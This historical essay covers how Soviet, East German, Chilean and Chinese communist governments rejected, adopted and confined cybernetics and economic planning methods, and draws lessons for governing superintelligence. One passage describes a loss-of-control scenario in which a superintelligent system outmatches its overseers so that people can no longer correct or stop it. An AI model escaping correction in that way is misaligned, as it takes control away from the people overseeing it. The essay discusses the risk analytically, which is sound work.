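# How socialist party-states absorbed cybernetics, and what that predicts for superintelligence

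## What a party-state is, how it planned, and what cybernetics offered

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies, centred on feedback. It took shape in the United States in the 1940s. By the early 1960s, Soviet economists and engineers were proposing to run the whole economy with it. It reached China largely through missile engineers, who also brought systems engineering, a set of methods for designing and managing a large project as a system of interacting parts. Chile tried a smaller project between 1971 and 1973, under its elected socialist president, Salvador Allende.

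The Soviet Union is gone, but the Chinese Communist Party still governs and must now decide how to respond to advanced AI. Earlier communist leaders faced a similar decision about cybernetics, a foreign science of control that some officials found useful and others found alarming. Their response is imperfect evidence of what a similar government might do with far more powerful machines.

### The party-state

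A party-state is a state in which one party controls appointments, policy and the main institutions, and permits no rival. The Soviet Union was one for almost all of its existence, and the People's Republic of China has been one since 1949. Both ruling parties followed Lenin's model of a disciplined party that claims to lead society because it has a scientific doctrine, Marxism. Lenin's followers took Marxism to be a science of history. They held that societies move through stages according to laws, and that a party that knows these laws can steer the country towards communism.

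That claim makes some sciences more politically sensitive than others. Unlike a metallurgist who develops a better alloy, a mathematician who argues that the same principles govern thermostats, nervous systems and whole societies is making claims about a subject the party considers its own.

The party ruled day to day by controlling appointments. Soviet party committees kept lists, known as the *nomenklatura*, of important posts and of the people fit to fill them. Nobody became a minister or the director of a major factory without the approval of the relevant committee. The Chinese party manages its officials, or cadres, in much the same way. The Politburo, a small committee of leaders, headed the Soviet system. Below it, the government, called the Council of Ministers after the Second World War, supervised ministries for heavy industry, light industry and so on.

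Soviet ministries were rivals. They competed for investment and materials and guarded their factories from everyone else, including their superiors. Sergo Ordzhonikidze ran heavy industry in the 1930s and sat on the Politburo, yet other officials gave orders to his factories behind his back. "Why the devil do we exist and why should I sit here?" he asked, as quoted in *Soviet Planning Archives* (Markevich and Gregory 2003), a study of the files that opened to scholars in the 1990s.

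### How officials made an annual plan

The State Planning Committee, Gosplan, drew up the national plans. Its main method was the material balance, a sheet for each good that matched supply with use in physical units: tonnes of steel, not roubles' worth. Linz, in *Material Balances*, gives the condition that each sheet had to meet:

production + stocks + imports = use by industry + use by households + exports

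In a market, a price rises when a good runs short, and buyers and sellers adjust. Soviet planners instead adjusted quantities directly. In 1973 Gosplan drew up balances for 1,943 important items, which made up about 70 percent of industrial production.

On paper, as Linz describes it, planning had three stages. Planners sent preliminary targets, called control figures, down the hierarchy to the factories. The factories sent back lists of the inputs they would need. Then the planners balanced supply and use.

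The files show that planning was messier in practice. Markevich and Gregory found that in the 1930s the Politburo dealt in broad totals, such as the output of heavy industry, grain collections and the investment budget. Gosplan's roughly seven hundred specialists had to turn these into targets for actual products, and the government usually approved their draft with few changes. Everyone below then bargained. Factories told their superiors tales of broken equipment to get targets lowered. Ministries tried to keep individual factories' plans from Gosplan, and at one point argued that handing over even basic information would endanger national security.

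Managers had good reason to withhold information from planners. A manager who met the output target could earn a bonus of up to 60 percent of the monthly wage, according to Linz. Managers knew that the targets would be high, so they ordered more inputs than they needed and understated what their plants could make. Beating the target by a wide margin was also unwise. Weitzman's *Material Balances Under Uncertainty* describes the "ratchet", in which planners based next year's target on this year's result, so a director who far exceeded one target faced a higher one the next year.

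Plans also came late and kept changing. Most steel-industry enterprises got final approval of their 1937 annual plans only in August or September of that year. At a meeting of industrial ministers in 1946, the minister for aviation complained that it would be better to have one plan than to change it twenty times. Stalin thought this flexibility was a strength. He wrote that any plan was approved only "as a first approximation".

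The historian Eugene Zaleski concluded that this was not planning, and that officials allocated resources ad hoc after adopting the plan. Markevich and Gregory are more cautious. They note that public universities in the West often get their budgets late as well, and that Soviet factories had working substitutes, such as preliminary agreements on the year's output, though superiors could cancel these at any time. It seems fair to describe the plan as a document whose terms were continually renegotiated. Most of this evidence comes from the 1930s, but Weitzman's account of the later system also describes plans that were still incomplete well into the period they covered.

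### One shortage of steel

The balances had a further problem, which would have remained even if every factory had told the truth. Take an invented balance for steel, in millions of tonnes:

| Sources | Amount | Uses | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 100 | Machine-building | 55 |
| Stocks | 4 | Construction and railways | 35 |
| Imports | 1 | Other domestic uses | 10 |
| | | Exports | 5 |
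| Total | 105 | Total | 105 |

Suppose the leadership decides to expand the Siberian oil industry, an example from the economist Alec Nove that Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017) quotes. The oilfields need pipe, machinery and perhaps a new railway line, all of which need steel, say 5 million tonnes more.

The planner can raise steel output by 5 million tonnes. But making steel also uses steel, for mining machines, rails and furnace repairs. If each tonne of steel takes a tenth of a tonne to make, the extra 5 million tonnes need another 0.5 million, which need another 0.05 million, and so on. The total increase is 5 ÷ (1 − 0.1), or about 5.6 million tonnes. If a tonne of steel also takes 1.5 tonnes of iron ore, the ore balance is now short by more than 8 million tonnes. The planner also has to revise the separate balance sheets for coking coal, electricity and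 rail freight. Mining more ore takes more machines, which increases the demand for steel again.

The planner can also leave output alone and take the 5 million tonnes from existing users. If machine-builders lose it, the machinery balance fails, and some of those machines were meant for mines and steelworks. It was easier to take it from low-priority users, usually makers of consumer goods. Weitzman describes these sectors as a cushion for planning errors. The shortages therefore fell partly on consumers, some of whom waited years for a refrigerator.

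The gap can also open without anyone making a decision. Planners estimated industry's needs from norms, which were standard amounts of input per unit of output. If domestic users in the table turn out to need 5 percent more steel than the norms allow, the plan is short by the same 5 million tonnes.

Planners working by hand could not trace every consequence of a change through nearly two thousand sheets, a task that seemed suited to a computer. Their difficulty was the practical side of the socialist calculation debate, in which economists had argued since the 1920s over whether anyone could calculate a sensible plan without market prices.

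### What Wiener proposed

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, named the new field after the Greek word for a steersman. He defined it in his subtitle as control and communication in the animal and the machine. A steersman keeps a ship on course by turning the rudder when the ship drifts, watching what happens, and turning it again.

A thermostat works the same way. Someone sets a goal of 20 degrees. The thermometer measures 18, and the thermostat detects the gap and turns the heater on. When the room reaches 20, it turns the heater off. This is feedback: information about the result of one action guides the next. The thermostat's feedback is called negative because it shrinks the gap. Positive feedback widens it, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

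These terms can also describe an economy. Suppose a planning office wants 10 million tonnes of steel in the warehouses, but reports show only 8 million. It orders 2 million more. If the reports are prompt, this order makes up the shortfall.

But suppose each report is one quarter old. The first order raises the stock from 8 to 10, but the newest report still shows 8, so the office orders another 2 and the stock reaches 12. When a report shows 12, the office cuts the stock by 2. The next report still shows 12, so the office cuts by 2 again and the stock falls to 8. The stock keeps swinging between 8 and 12 for as long as the office follows its rule, even though every official calculates correctly.

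False reports do as much damage as late ones. Unlike a thermometer, a factory director whose bonus depends on the figures he reports has a reason to falsify them. A faster computer would process those figures sooner but would not make them more accurate.

Cybernetics still appealed to planners. Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) describes how Soviet "economic cyberneticians" treated planning as one giant feedback system, and the economy as an "enormous number of various interconnected control loops". They wanted to make the economy fully controllable by managing its flows of information. This matched the planners' own view of their work, in which a centre sets goals and corrects deviations. It also implied that the trouble was slow and patchy information, which machines could fix without changes to state ownership or the party's rule. Soviet critics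 had attacked cybernetics as a reactionary pseudoscience only a few years earlier, as Gerovitch (2002) recounts in *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak*, but it must have looked helpful to planners who were short of steel.

### What Wiener feared

Wiener was much less cheerful and saw automatic machines as both "threat and promise". In a passage that Radical Notes reposted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he argued that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, because no labourer with a pick and shovel can live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. The new revolution would do the same to the human brain. He thought skilled scientists and administrators might survive it, but a person of average attainments would have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for.

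In August 1949 Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the car workers' union, to warn him about automatic machinery and its consequences for factory workers. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he expected automation to cause a depression that would ruin many industries, and called the new industrial revolution a "two-edged sword". He also distrusted the people most likely to own the machines. According to The New York Review of Books, he decided after the atomic bombings of Japan to have nothing more to do with government or industry, because he feared what secret military and industrial organisations would do with computers.

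Wiener thought a society keeps its balance through open communication, and that control over the means of communication is the strongest force pushing it off balance. He had both McCarthy's America and Stalin's Russia in mind, according to Baltic Worlds. Soviet planners took from cybernetics the idea of a centre that steers, which a Leninist party could easily accept. But Wiener's own version implied that a centre which also controls what people may say will damage the signals it steers by, and that was an argument against the party.

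### Planning computers, transformative AI and superintelligence

In the 1961 preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener reported on machines that learned to play draughts. They adjusted the weight they gave to features of the board, such as the number and mobility of the pieces, according to which games they won. After 10 to 20 hours of learning, a machine could beat the person who programmed it.

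Planning computers of that period only did arithmetic. Officials chose the goal and supplied the figures, and they could ignore a result they disliked, as they often ignored their own plans.

Transformative AI means AI whose effects on the economy and society would match those of the industrial revolution. The definition concerns effects, so a system could meet it without being cleverer than people at everything. Wiener expected something close to this from automation. A planning computer takes over the clerk's sums, while transformative AI would take over much of the daily work of clerks, engineers, factory directors and ministers' advisers.

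Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. A draughts program can beat its author, but only at draughts. A superintelligent system would outmatch its overseers at strategy, persuasion and science, and also at judging whether its own advice was sound. An official who could overrule a planning computer might be unable to tell when to overrule a superintelligent one. In the worst case, people could no longer correct or stop the system, which AI researchers call loss of control. Soviet officials feared other officials, but they never had to fear losing control to a computer.

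A ruling party might see a powerful technology of control as a tool, a promise or a threat, and quite possibly as all three at once. Officials who see a tool use it for existing work, such as accounts, forecasts or policing, and keep authority where it was. Leaders who see a promise write it into doctrine, as a way to achieve abundance or as proof that their system is better. Those who see a threat restrict it because they fear the party will lose control of decisions or information. A ministry's decision to open its books to somebody else's computer is more reliable evidence of these attitudes than a paragraph in a party programme, because the ministry gives up something it wanted to keep, while writing the paragraph requires almost no sacrifice.

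Chile helps show how much party rule in particular explains, because its government tried to use cybernetics without being a party-state. Allende was elected in 1970 at the head of a coalition whose parties often disagreed. He could not fill every post from a party list or ban a rival, and his opponents held the majority in Congress and published newspapers against him until the military coup of 1973. But his government had nationalised a good deal of industry and wanted to manage it with cybernetics. Its British adviser, Stafford Beer, built on requisite variety, the principle that a controller needs as wide a range of responses as the disturbances it faces. If Chileans ran into the same troubles as Soviet planners, one-party rule can hardly be the whole explanation. Party rule becomes a more likely cause if they escaped some of those troubles, though a two-year project in a small country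 under economic siege is weak evidence on its own.

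## How party doctrine rejected, adopted and then confined cybernetics

In the early 1950s, party ideologists treated cybernetics as an American fraud, and Soviet planners could not openly use it until the ideologists accepted it. In 1961 party leaders wrote it into their programme for building communism. By the early 1970s officials routinely used its vocabulary, and few people still expected it to change much. Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, considers this a fairly ordinary history for a Soviet science.

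Party leaders may have reversed their positions on cybernetics because they judged it by Marxist doctrine and then revised their judgement. Or generals, administrators and rival politicians may have decided what they wanted and left philosophers to justify it. To predict how such a party will treat a new foreign science, its theoretical journals are the better guide if doctrine decided, and its budgets and appointments if military need and factional rivalry did.

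### The press campaign, 1950 to 1954

*Time* magazine's cover of 23 January 1950 showed the Harvard Mark III, an early American computer, in a naval uniform, with the line "Can Man Build a Superman?" Soviet journalists had to fill a quota of anti-American copy. In May, Boris Agapov, science editor of the *Literary Gazette*, mocked the capitalist's "sweet dream" of replacing class-conscious workers with obedient robots. According to Gerovitch in *Nautilus*, Agapov had not read Wiener's *Cybernetics* and took what he knew from *Time*, possibly most of it from the cover.

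No Soviet authority seems to have commissioned the article, but other writers took it as an official signal, and libraries withdrew Wiener's book. The psychologist Mikhail Yaroshevsky wrote the next attacks, borrowing most of his arguments from Agapov. Yaroshevsky had come across cybernetics in an American semantics journal and mistook it for a branch of semantics, so he called its followers "semanticists-cannibals". He also accused them of wanting to exterminate most of humanity, citing Wiener's warning that automation would devalue the human brain. Wiener had meant that warning as a criticism of capitalism.

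T-invariant, a Russian science publication, recounts that the secret police arrested Yaroshevsky in 1938 and tortured him into a false confession. During a later ideological campaign, he left Moscow for Tajikistan within two days rather than inform on his teacher. On this account, he most likely believed what he wrote in his articles rather than writing them to order.

In a summary on the site *History of Cybernetics*, Gerovitch argues that Cold War propaganda generated the campaign without anybody planning it. He compares it to "Russian scandal", a parlour game in which a story changes as players whisper it down a line. Each critic worked from earlier critics and went a step further. By October 1953 a writer signing as "Materialist" was claiming in *Questions of Philosophy*, the leading Soviet philosophical journal, that capitalists had turned to pseudo-sciences in "the depth of their despair".

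The accusations contradicted one another. The official philosophy, dialectical materialism, held that everything is matter in development, and that life, thought and society each have their own laws, which can't be reduced to mechanics. Critics accused Wiener of violating both principles. They called him an "idealist", someone who believes in things that are not material, because he had written that information is neither matter nor energy, and a "mechanist" because he had compared brains to machines. The entry in the 1954 edition of the *Concise Dictionary of Philosophy* contained a further contradiction. It called cybernetics a "reactionary pseudoscience", which would presumably give it little military use, but added that the instigators of a new world war were using it in "their dirty, practical affairs".

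Critics partly avoided this problem by praising the machines while condemning the theory. One called the computer a "real scientific and technical achievement", and none objected to its use for automation or scientific calculation. But mostly they had no reason to be consistent, because a writer who needed something to denounce could use any available charge.

Historians still disagree about how far the party directed the campaign against cybernetics. The campaign was small, with perhaps ten publications. Yuri Zhdanov, who ran the party's science department, recalled that Stalin never opposed cybernetics and did what he could to advance computing. Shilov (2014), in *Reefs of Myths*, blames an ideology that claimed a monopoly on ideas, and he treats the articles as strict instructions from the party's ideological authorities. Krushanov, in *Towards the history of cybernetics in the USSR*,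 proposes revising the common belief that Soviet philosophers persecuted the science.

The contrast with genetics supports Gerovitch. In 1948 the agronomist Trofim Lysenko denounced genetics in a speech that Stalin edited by hand, and Lysenko's followers wanted the geneticists' institutes for themselves. No one like Lysenko led the campaign against cybernetics, and no Soviet leader had put his name to it. Nobody stood to gain laboratories from it either, because officially cybernetics had none. These differences probably made the campaign easier to call off.

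### Military computing under neutral words

In January 1950, the month of the *Time* cover, the Soviet government secretly ordered two rival teams to build large computers. The Academy of Sciences produced the BESM, and the Ministry of Machine-Building produced the Strela. *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War* (Gerovitch, 2001) describes how their engineers had to "overtake and surpass" Western science and "criticize and destroy" it at the same time, as two official slogans demanded.

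Soviet scientists and engineers kept the technical content of each foreign theory, which they treated as neutral, and gave up its philosophical claims to be denounced. They did much of this by changing vocabulary. Engineers wrote "storage" where Americans wrote "memory", and "data" for "information". A colleague warned Sergei Lebedev, who designed the first Soviet stored-program computer, to avoid even "logical operations", since logic belonged to philosophers. The Russian editor of Claude Shannon's "Mathematical Theory of Communication", the founding paper of information theory, retitled it "The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission". In his preface, he blamed "philosophizing ignoramuses" for casting a shadow on a useful theory.

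In a secret report of 1952, Lebedev and the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh dismissed comparisons between computers and brains as "totally absurd". They then noted that the Soviet Union had three large computers under construction, while the United States had eleven in operation and ten more on the way, and asked for urgent measures. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union*, some of Lebedev's colleagues published denunciations of Wiener alongside praise for their own research, which plainly used his ideas.

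Disguising the computer as a giant calculator made it hard to propose using one to model an economy or a living cell. At a discussion in 1954, the engineer Nikolai Matiukhin argued that a socialist country in particular should mechanise its planning with computers. Three years later he joined a team designing an air-defence network, and he stayed in military work.

He also faced a shortage of computer time, which may have been a bigger obstacle than ideology. Economists would have waited a long time for a turn even if Agapov had written nothing. When the Academy opened an ostensibly civilian computing centre in 1955, a commission recommended reserving at least 20 percent of machine time for unclassified science. But its members were all leading defence researchers, and they often quietly divided the hours among themselves. The cosmonaut Georgii Grechko, who worked there, remembered the nuclear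 scientists using the BESM by day and the rocket designers by night, with "maybe five minutes for the Institute of Theoretical Astronomy".

### The rehabilitation of 1955

Anatoly Kitov, a young military engineer, began the effort to rehabilitate cybernetics. In 1952 he found a copy of Wiener's *Cybernetics* in the secret library of the bureau that was building the Strela computer, and decided that it was serious science. He drafted an article defending it and took the draft to his former teacher, the mathematician Alexei Lyapunov. The two then visited Sergei Sobolev at his country house. Sobolev was deputy director of the Institute of Atomic Energy and supervised the calculations for the bomb. It is not clear how much of the article he wrote, but his position would probably have deterred most philosophers from calling him a dupe of imperialism.

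According to Peters, the editors of *Questions of Philosophy*, which was still printing attacks on cybernetics, agreed to publish if the party gave permission. They may have expected a refusal they could blame on somebody else. But officials in the party's science section heard Kitov and Lyapunov out and agreed that the attitude to cybernetics had to change. They objected only to changing it at once, saying "An instantaneous split is not possible", and asked for some public lectures first.

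Lyapunov and Kitov lectured on cybernetics with tacit approval in 1953 and 1954, although the party's own dictionary called it a pseudoscience. "Materialist" published his attack on it during the same period. A central office that was testing cybernetics against Marxism is unlikely to have allowed both.

*The Main Features of Cybernetics* appeared in August 1955, over two years after Stalin's death. Its three signatories defined the field as a set of theories of information, automatic computers and control by feedback, using the word "theory" six times. They asked readers to compare brains and computers "from a functional point of view", that is, by what they do. They presented Wiener as a sharp critic of capitalism. They also cast suspicion on their opponents by suggesting that foreign reactionaries might have spread the idealist reading of cybernetics on purpose, to confuse Soviet scientists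 and hold the country back.

The three mathematicians quoted only one line from Wiener, his remark that information is neither matter nor energy. Critics had called it a straight road to religion. Wiener had added that no materialism that fails to admit this can survive, and the mathematicians offered this addition as proof that he was a materialist. The official philosophy had not changed since 1953, but readers with different purposes drew opposite verdicts from it and from the same remark.

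Gerovitch writes in Nautilus that the authors did not try to reconcile cybernetics with dialectical materialism, and simply argued that it worked and must therefore be correct. Peters finds more ritual language in the text, including a closing call to "unmask" hostile ideology. Both are probably describing the same tactic, in which the authors based their argument on the usefulness of computers and added ritual phrases to make it safe to print.

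The next article in the same issue, by Ernest Kolman, gave cybernetics ideological cover. Kolman was an unlikely defender, an old Bolshevik who had a long record of denouncing mathematicians and had defended Lysenko. Colleagues called him the "dark angel". He had also spent time in a labour camp for straying from the party line. His article gave cybernetics a respectable ancestry of French physicists, Russian engineers and a St Petersburg maker of calculating machines, but omitted that the machine maker was Swedish.

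Kolman's best argument, from a 1954 lecture, relied on American budgets rather than Marx as evidence of the value of cybernetics. If cybernetics were nonsense, he asked, why would the enemy spend enormous sums on institutes, congresses and journals for it when there were cheaper ways to make propaganda? The inference was fairly good. It also gave Soviet officials a permanent reason to copy whatever their rival took seriously.

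### Berg's Council and the 1961 Programme

Aksel Berg, an engineer and admiral who had served as deputy minister of defence in charge of radar, had written secret reports that blamed the suppression of cybernetics for the Soviet lag in information science. Russian translations of Wiener's books came out in 1958. In April 1959 Berg asked the leadership of the Academy of Sciences for a body to coordinate the field, and the Academy created the Council on Cybernetics, with Berg as chairman and Lyapunov as his deputy.

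Berg was good at publicity. His Council sponsored radio talks, television programmes and hundreds of lectures, and in 1961 it launched a series of volumes called *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, which worried some readers in Washington. That October the Twenty-Second Party Congress adopted a new Programme, the party's statement of how the country would reach communism, and declared cybernetics one of the major tools for doing so. Khrushchev told delegates that it was "imperative" to apply cybernetics more widely in production, research, planning, accounting and management. Newspapers started calling computers "machines of communism".

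Official favour for cybernetics helped people who had little interest in control theory. Lysenko still had Khrushchev's support, so geneticists protected their work by calling it "biological cybernetics". Economists who wanted to use mathematics called theirs "economic cybernetics". The Council also took in physiologists who doubted Ivan Pavlov's officially backed theory of conditioned reflexes, and linguists who studied language as a formal structure.

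Gerovitch calls the common language of these groups "cyberspeak". Its speakers described cells, brains, factories and whole societies in terms of information, feedback and control, and treated computer simulation as a universal way to solve problems. They contrasted it with the ideological language of the Stalin years, which Gerovitch calls "newspeak", after George Orwell. A review of his book in Computing Reviews lists "formalism", "reactionary" and "subjectivism" as examples of newspeak. Such words could condemn almost anything in any field, whereas a claim in cyberspeak at least looked as though calculation could show it to be wrong. For scientists who had lived through the campaigns, this was a reform in itself, because it gave less influence over disputes to the people who had won them by quotation.

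The more ambitious reformers wanted to change the economy as well, and some proposed a national computer network to run it. Others wanted only better arguments. Both groups hoped decisions would follow from data and algorithms, which would leave party officials with less to decide.

### How reform became routine

The Council grew from 170 projects at 29 institutions in 1962 to 500 projects at 150 institutions in 1967. It added sections for chemistry, transport, law, psychology and many other fields, and its leading members could not agree on what cybernetics was. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov based it on information, Lyapunov on set theory, and others on causal networks or algebraic logic. About a thousand specialists at a 1962 conference settled on "the purposeful control of complex dynamic systems", a definition that excluded very little. The biologist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky began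 using "cybernetics" to mean a mess, and called putting a letter in the wrong envelope "a complete cybernetics".

Career-minded scientists also found that using the word "cybernetics" helped them get funding. In 1962 Berg planned to extend the Council to cover nearly all of Soviet science, and one researcher complained to Lyapunov that Berg "only demands paperwork". Lyapunov refused to write for the *Service of Communism* volumes and gradually lost influence.

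Party officials, meanwhile, had learned the language of cybernetics. Peters points out that its terms easily fitted what they already did. "Feedback" could describe the letters and reports that reached leaders from below, which the party already cited as evidence of its "socialist democracy". "Noise reduction" could serve as a technical name for censorship. Gerovitch calls the result "CyberNewspeak", a blend of the reformers' language and the language they had meant to replace.

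An official could now promise scientific management without opening his books to anyone or giving up an appointment. When ministries bought computers in the 1970s, they kept their structures and powers. Gerovitch judges that by then the cyberneticians no longer challenged orthodoxy and that tactical use of their vocabulary had overtaken their original aims. Several of the bolder ones emigrated, including the computer scientist Valentin Turchin and the linguist Igor Mel'čuk.

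Cybernetics would probably have lost its force in any country once it took in geology, law and the theory of algorithms, so the loss should not be attributed to a plan by party officials. As Peters notes, the field had already fallen out of fashion in Western universities by 1964, while it was still flourishing in the Soviet Union. No ruling party caused that Western decline. The Soviet party did, however, have a monopoly over promotion and publication. Scientists who wanted a new institute had to describe it in terms that officials liked, and after a decade of such applications those terms contained little that officials might object to.

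### East Germany

East Germany's ruling Socialist Unity Party condemned cybernetics in the 1950s. Baker's *Red Helmsman* traces how cybernetics then became one of the main philosophical currents among party intellectuals. The East German leadership embraced it more warmly than the Soviet leadership, which let it stagnate, but the East Germans later turned against it in public.

Much of that rise was due to Georg Klaus, a philosopher whom colleagues had regarded as a loyal party man. Klaus persuaded the party leadership that cybernetics was compatible with Marxism-Leninism. In 1961 Dietz, the party's central publishing house, published his book on cybernetics from a philosophical viewpoint. His collaborator Rainer Thiel remembers the party leader, Walter Ulbricht, supporting the effort. Thiel and his wife also translated a Soviet introduction to the subject, which went into a second edition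 within a year. Thiel said in an interview, cited by the Marxist magazine Cosmonaut, that he and Klaus made little progress until they published in *Einheit*, the party's theoretical journal.

Ulbricht had practical reasons to support cybernetics. In the 1960s he was trying to loosen the planned economy by giving enterprises more flexibility, and a science of self-regulating systems suited that policy. It also suited people who wanted more loosening than he did, some of whom used talk of feedback as a ruse to pursue it. A system that depends on feedback must let information travel upwards, and some of that information might show that the organisation or its foundations are badly designed. Party leaders saw this danger early. Both Ulbricht and the party's chief ideologist, Kurt Hager, kept insisting that the party's role would grow as socialism developed.

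In April 1969 *Neues Deutschland*, the party newspaper, ran a profile of the Soviet cyberneticist Viktor Glushkov as "the man who comes from the future". The same year it published a five-page article by Hager rejecting the influence of cybernetics. Vahrenkamp (2019) dates the end of cybernetics' public role in East Germany to Hager's article; afterwards the field survived quietly in universities. Erich Honecker replaced Ulbricht in 1971 and dismissed cybernetics and systems research as "pseudoscience", the word the Soviet dictionary had used seventeen years earlier.

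The change of leader clearly mattered, but it cannot be the only cause. Roesler notes that Ulbricht's economic adviser, Wolfgang Berger, was sidelined from 1971, but Hager wrote two years earlier, while Ulbricht was still in office.

Operations research, the mathematics of practical decisions such as how to route goods trains at the lowest cost, fared better than cybernetics in East Germany. Planners applied it to freight with enthusiasm, and its specialists won university chairs that cyberneticians never got. The mathematics in the two fields overlapped a good deal, but nobody working on freight schedules claimed, as cyberneticians did, to have a general theory of how societies steer themselves.

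### China in the 1980s

Chinese intellectuals took up systems theory in the decade after Mao's death. Wang writes in *Five Moments in the History of Chinese Cybernetics* that the poet Hai Zi taught cybernetics and systems theory alongside aesthetics at a law university in Beijing. In 1985 he and his friends founded an association for "legal systems" to apply the theory to law.

Qian Xuesen, the country's leading missile scientist, inspired them and gave the main address at their first national symposium. He had wanted for some time to apply his methods from rocketry to government. In 1979 he proposed an archive and a computer network that would let the state store and retrieve people's suggestions. He also promoted research into paranormal powers, which suggests how uncritical the decade's enthusiasms were.

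In 1984 Qian and a co-author, Wu Shihuan, answered the old doctrinal objection directly. They wrote that the tools and principles of the bourgeoisie "can also be used by the proletariat", and that Marxists should keep analysing things by class but stop "indiscriminately assigning class labels". On this argument a technique has no class, and what matters is whom it serves. Soviet engineers had separated core from shell in the same way in 1952, but they had hidden the argument in a translator's preface, which Qian had no need to do. His argument also meant that the party would control the technology, because technology would extend the reach of the proletariat and in China the party speaks for the proletariat.

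Jin Guantao, who had trained as a chemist, applied systems theory to Chinese history. In *Prosperity and Crisis* (1984), he and his wife, Liu Qingfeng, analyzed imperial China as a system. They wanted to know why, for some two thousand years, dynasties kept collapsing but the same kind of society kept coming back.

Jin and Liu took their answer from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who formulated the law of requisite variety that Beer used in Chile. An ordinary stable system, like a thermostat, corrects small disturbances. Ashby called a system "ultrastable" if it can also survive large ones. When its vital quantities leave their safe range, it changes its own settings until it finds an arrangement that works. In Jin and Liu's model, imperial China had three connected parts: an economy of landlords and peasants, a bureaucratic state, and Confucian ideology. Scholar-officials linked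 the state to the ideology. As a dynasty aged, corruption and the concentration of land built up until the structure failed. Rebellion then reset the system by sweeping away the officials and the great estates. Confucian families and learning survived, and the victors rebuilt the old order from them because they had no other model.

The book was about imperial China, but a reader in 1984 could easily see that the People's Republic also had a single doctrine and a single corps of officials that supported each other. Jin also helped to edit *Towards the Future*, a popular series of books on science and social thought. In 1988 state television broadcast *River Elegy*, a documentary series that took up his thesis and urged China to open to the outside world.

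After the army crushed the protests of June 1989, the party banned *River Elegy* and the *Towards the Future* series stopped. Bao Zunxin, its chief editor, went to prison. Jin and Liu continued their work in Hong Kong. The crackdown did not harm systems theory itself, and Qian was still honoured, but for a time mainland publications no longer used the theory to ask whether a political order was defective.

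The 1989 crackdown is a crude test, because the party was suppressing liberal intellectuals of every kind and would surely have gone after Jin's circle even if they had been poets. Comparing the two men's projects is still useful. Qian's archive would have brought citizens' suggestions to the leadership, whereas Jin and Liu's model included the whole system of rulers and doctrine, so readers could examine that system for faults.

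### Doctrine, military need or faction

Military need explains much of the Soviet story, including the computers built in secret during the campaign and Sobolev's usefulness in 1955. It also fits the fate of neighbouring sciences. In 1949 physicists reportedly headed off an ideological purge by pointing out that the atomic bomb depended on relativity and quantum mechanics, while geneticists had no comparable weapon to cite. Not all historians accept this explanation. Gerovitch reports that one colleague credits the physicists' skill or luck in political games, and that another thinks reversals of fortune under Stalin were arbitrary.

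Politics after Stalin is a better explanation than military need for the inclusion of cybernetics in the 1961 party programme. The armed forces had already been using cybernetics for a decade. They had Wiener's book in their closed libraries and neutral words to discuss it with, so they gained nothing from seeing it in the programme. Khrushchev, however, had denounced Stalin and needed a scientific route to communism that did not come from him. Berg and Lyapunov happened to have one ready. In East Germany, too, cybernetics gained favour during Ulbricht's reforms and lost it when they ended.

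Doctrine looks weak by comparison if it means the tenets of dialectical materialism, since philosophers who knew those tenets well condemned cybernetics in 1953 and endorsed it in 1955. But doctrine did control how long adoption took and how much was lost in the meantime. Soviet readers waited ten years for a translation of Wiener, and early Soviet computing developed without regard to economics and biology.

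Yet the party never gave up its right to lead. The Ukrainian computer designer Boris Malinovsky thought that cybernetics was resented because it claimed to offer a scientific basis for controlling society, one drawn from mathematics and statistics instead of Marxism-Leninism. T-invariant similarly describes party officials who saw it as an attempt by technicians to gain a share in government. The same concern would explain why East German freight planners kept their chairs while Klaus's science lost its platform, and why Qian kept his honours while Jin's series closed. Showing that the science was good Marxism did not help much in any of these cases, since Klaus had already shown that to the satisfaction of his own party's publisher.

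Whether to call this doctrine or self-interest is partly a matter of words, because a Leninist party's central belief is that it ought to be in charge, so its convictions and interests seldom conflict. They could conflict if a science promised the leadership something it badly wanted, such as an economic plan that balanced, but required it to let somebody else's calculations decide. Soviet mathematicians were making an offer of that kind in the 1960s.

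## Computing an optimal plan

The mathematicians offered a method, developed by Leonid Kantorovich of Leningrad University, for calculating the best possible plan and a price for every scarce resource. It answered some, but not all, of the objections that sceptics had raised in the socialist calculation debate.

### The calculation debate

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (Mises 1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises asked how a state that owned all the factories, mines and land would decide whether to build a railway. The railway would save labour and fuel but use up steel, timber and labour that other projects needed. In a market economy, an engineer can add up these costs because each input has a money price that reflects what other buyers would pay for it. A state that owns all the inputs never buys or sells them, so they have no such prices.

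Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, reconstruct Mises's argument in order to attack it. Mises considered whether planners could compare projects by looking at the goods themselves, by counting hours of labour, or by using market prices, and he argued that none of these would work under socialism. A lone farmer can weigh pasture against hunting without any unit of account, but no single mind can do this for an industrial economy. Hours of labour leave out natural resources and treat a surgeon's hour like a porter's. Market prices for machines and materials require a market in them, which socialism abolishes. Planners choosing between projects would therefore be "groping in the dark".

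The economists Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had already shown that an ideal socialist economy and a competitive market would satisfy the same equations. Friedrich Hayek, Mises's younger colleague, replied that in practice nobody could solve so many equations. In 1945 he added a deeper objection, that the facts needed to solve them do not exist in any one place. A foreman knows which machine is overheating, and a merchant knows which warehouse has room this week. Much of this knowledge is never written down. When tin runs short, its price rises, and thousands of users economise on it without having to know why.

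The Polish economist Oskar Lange had answered the point about equations in 1936. A planning board could announce prices, let the managers of state factories decide what to buy and make, then raise the price of whatever ran short and lower the price of whatever piled up. Eventually supply would match demand without anyone having to solve the equations. Mises's followers objected that this method finds the right prices only if technologies and tastes stay the same, and in a real economy they keep changing.

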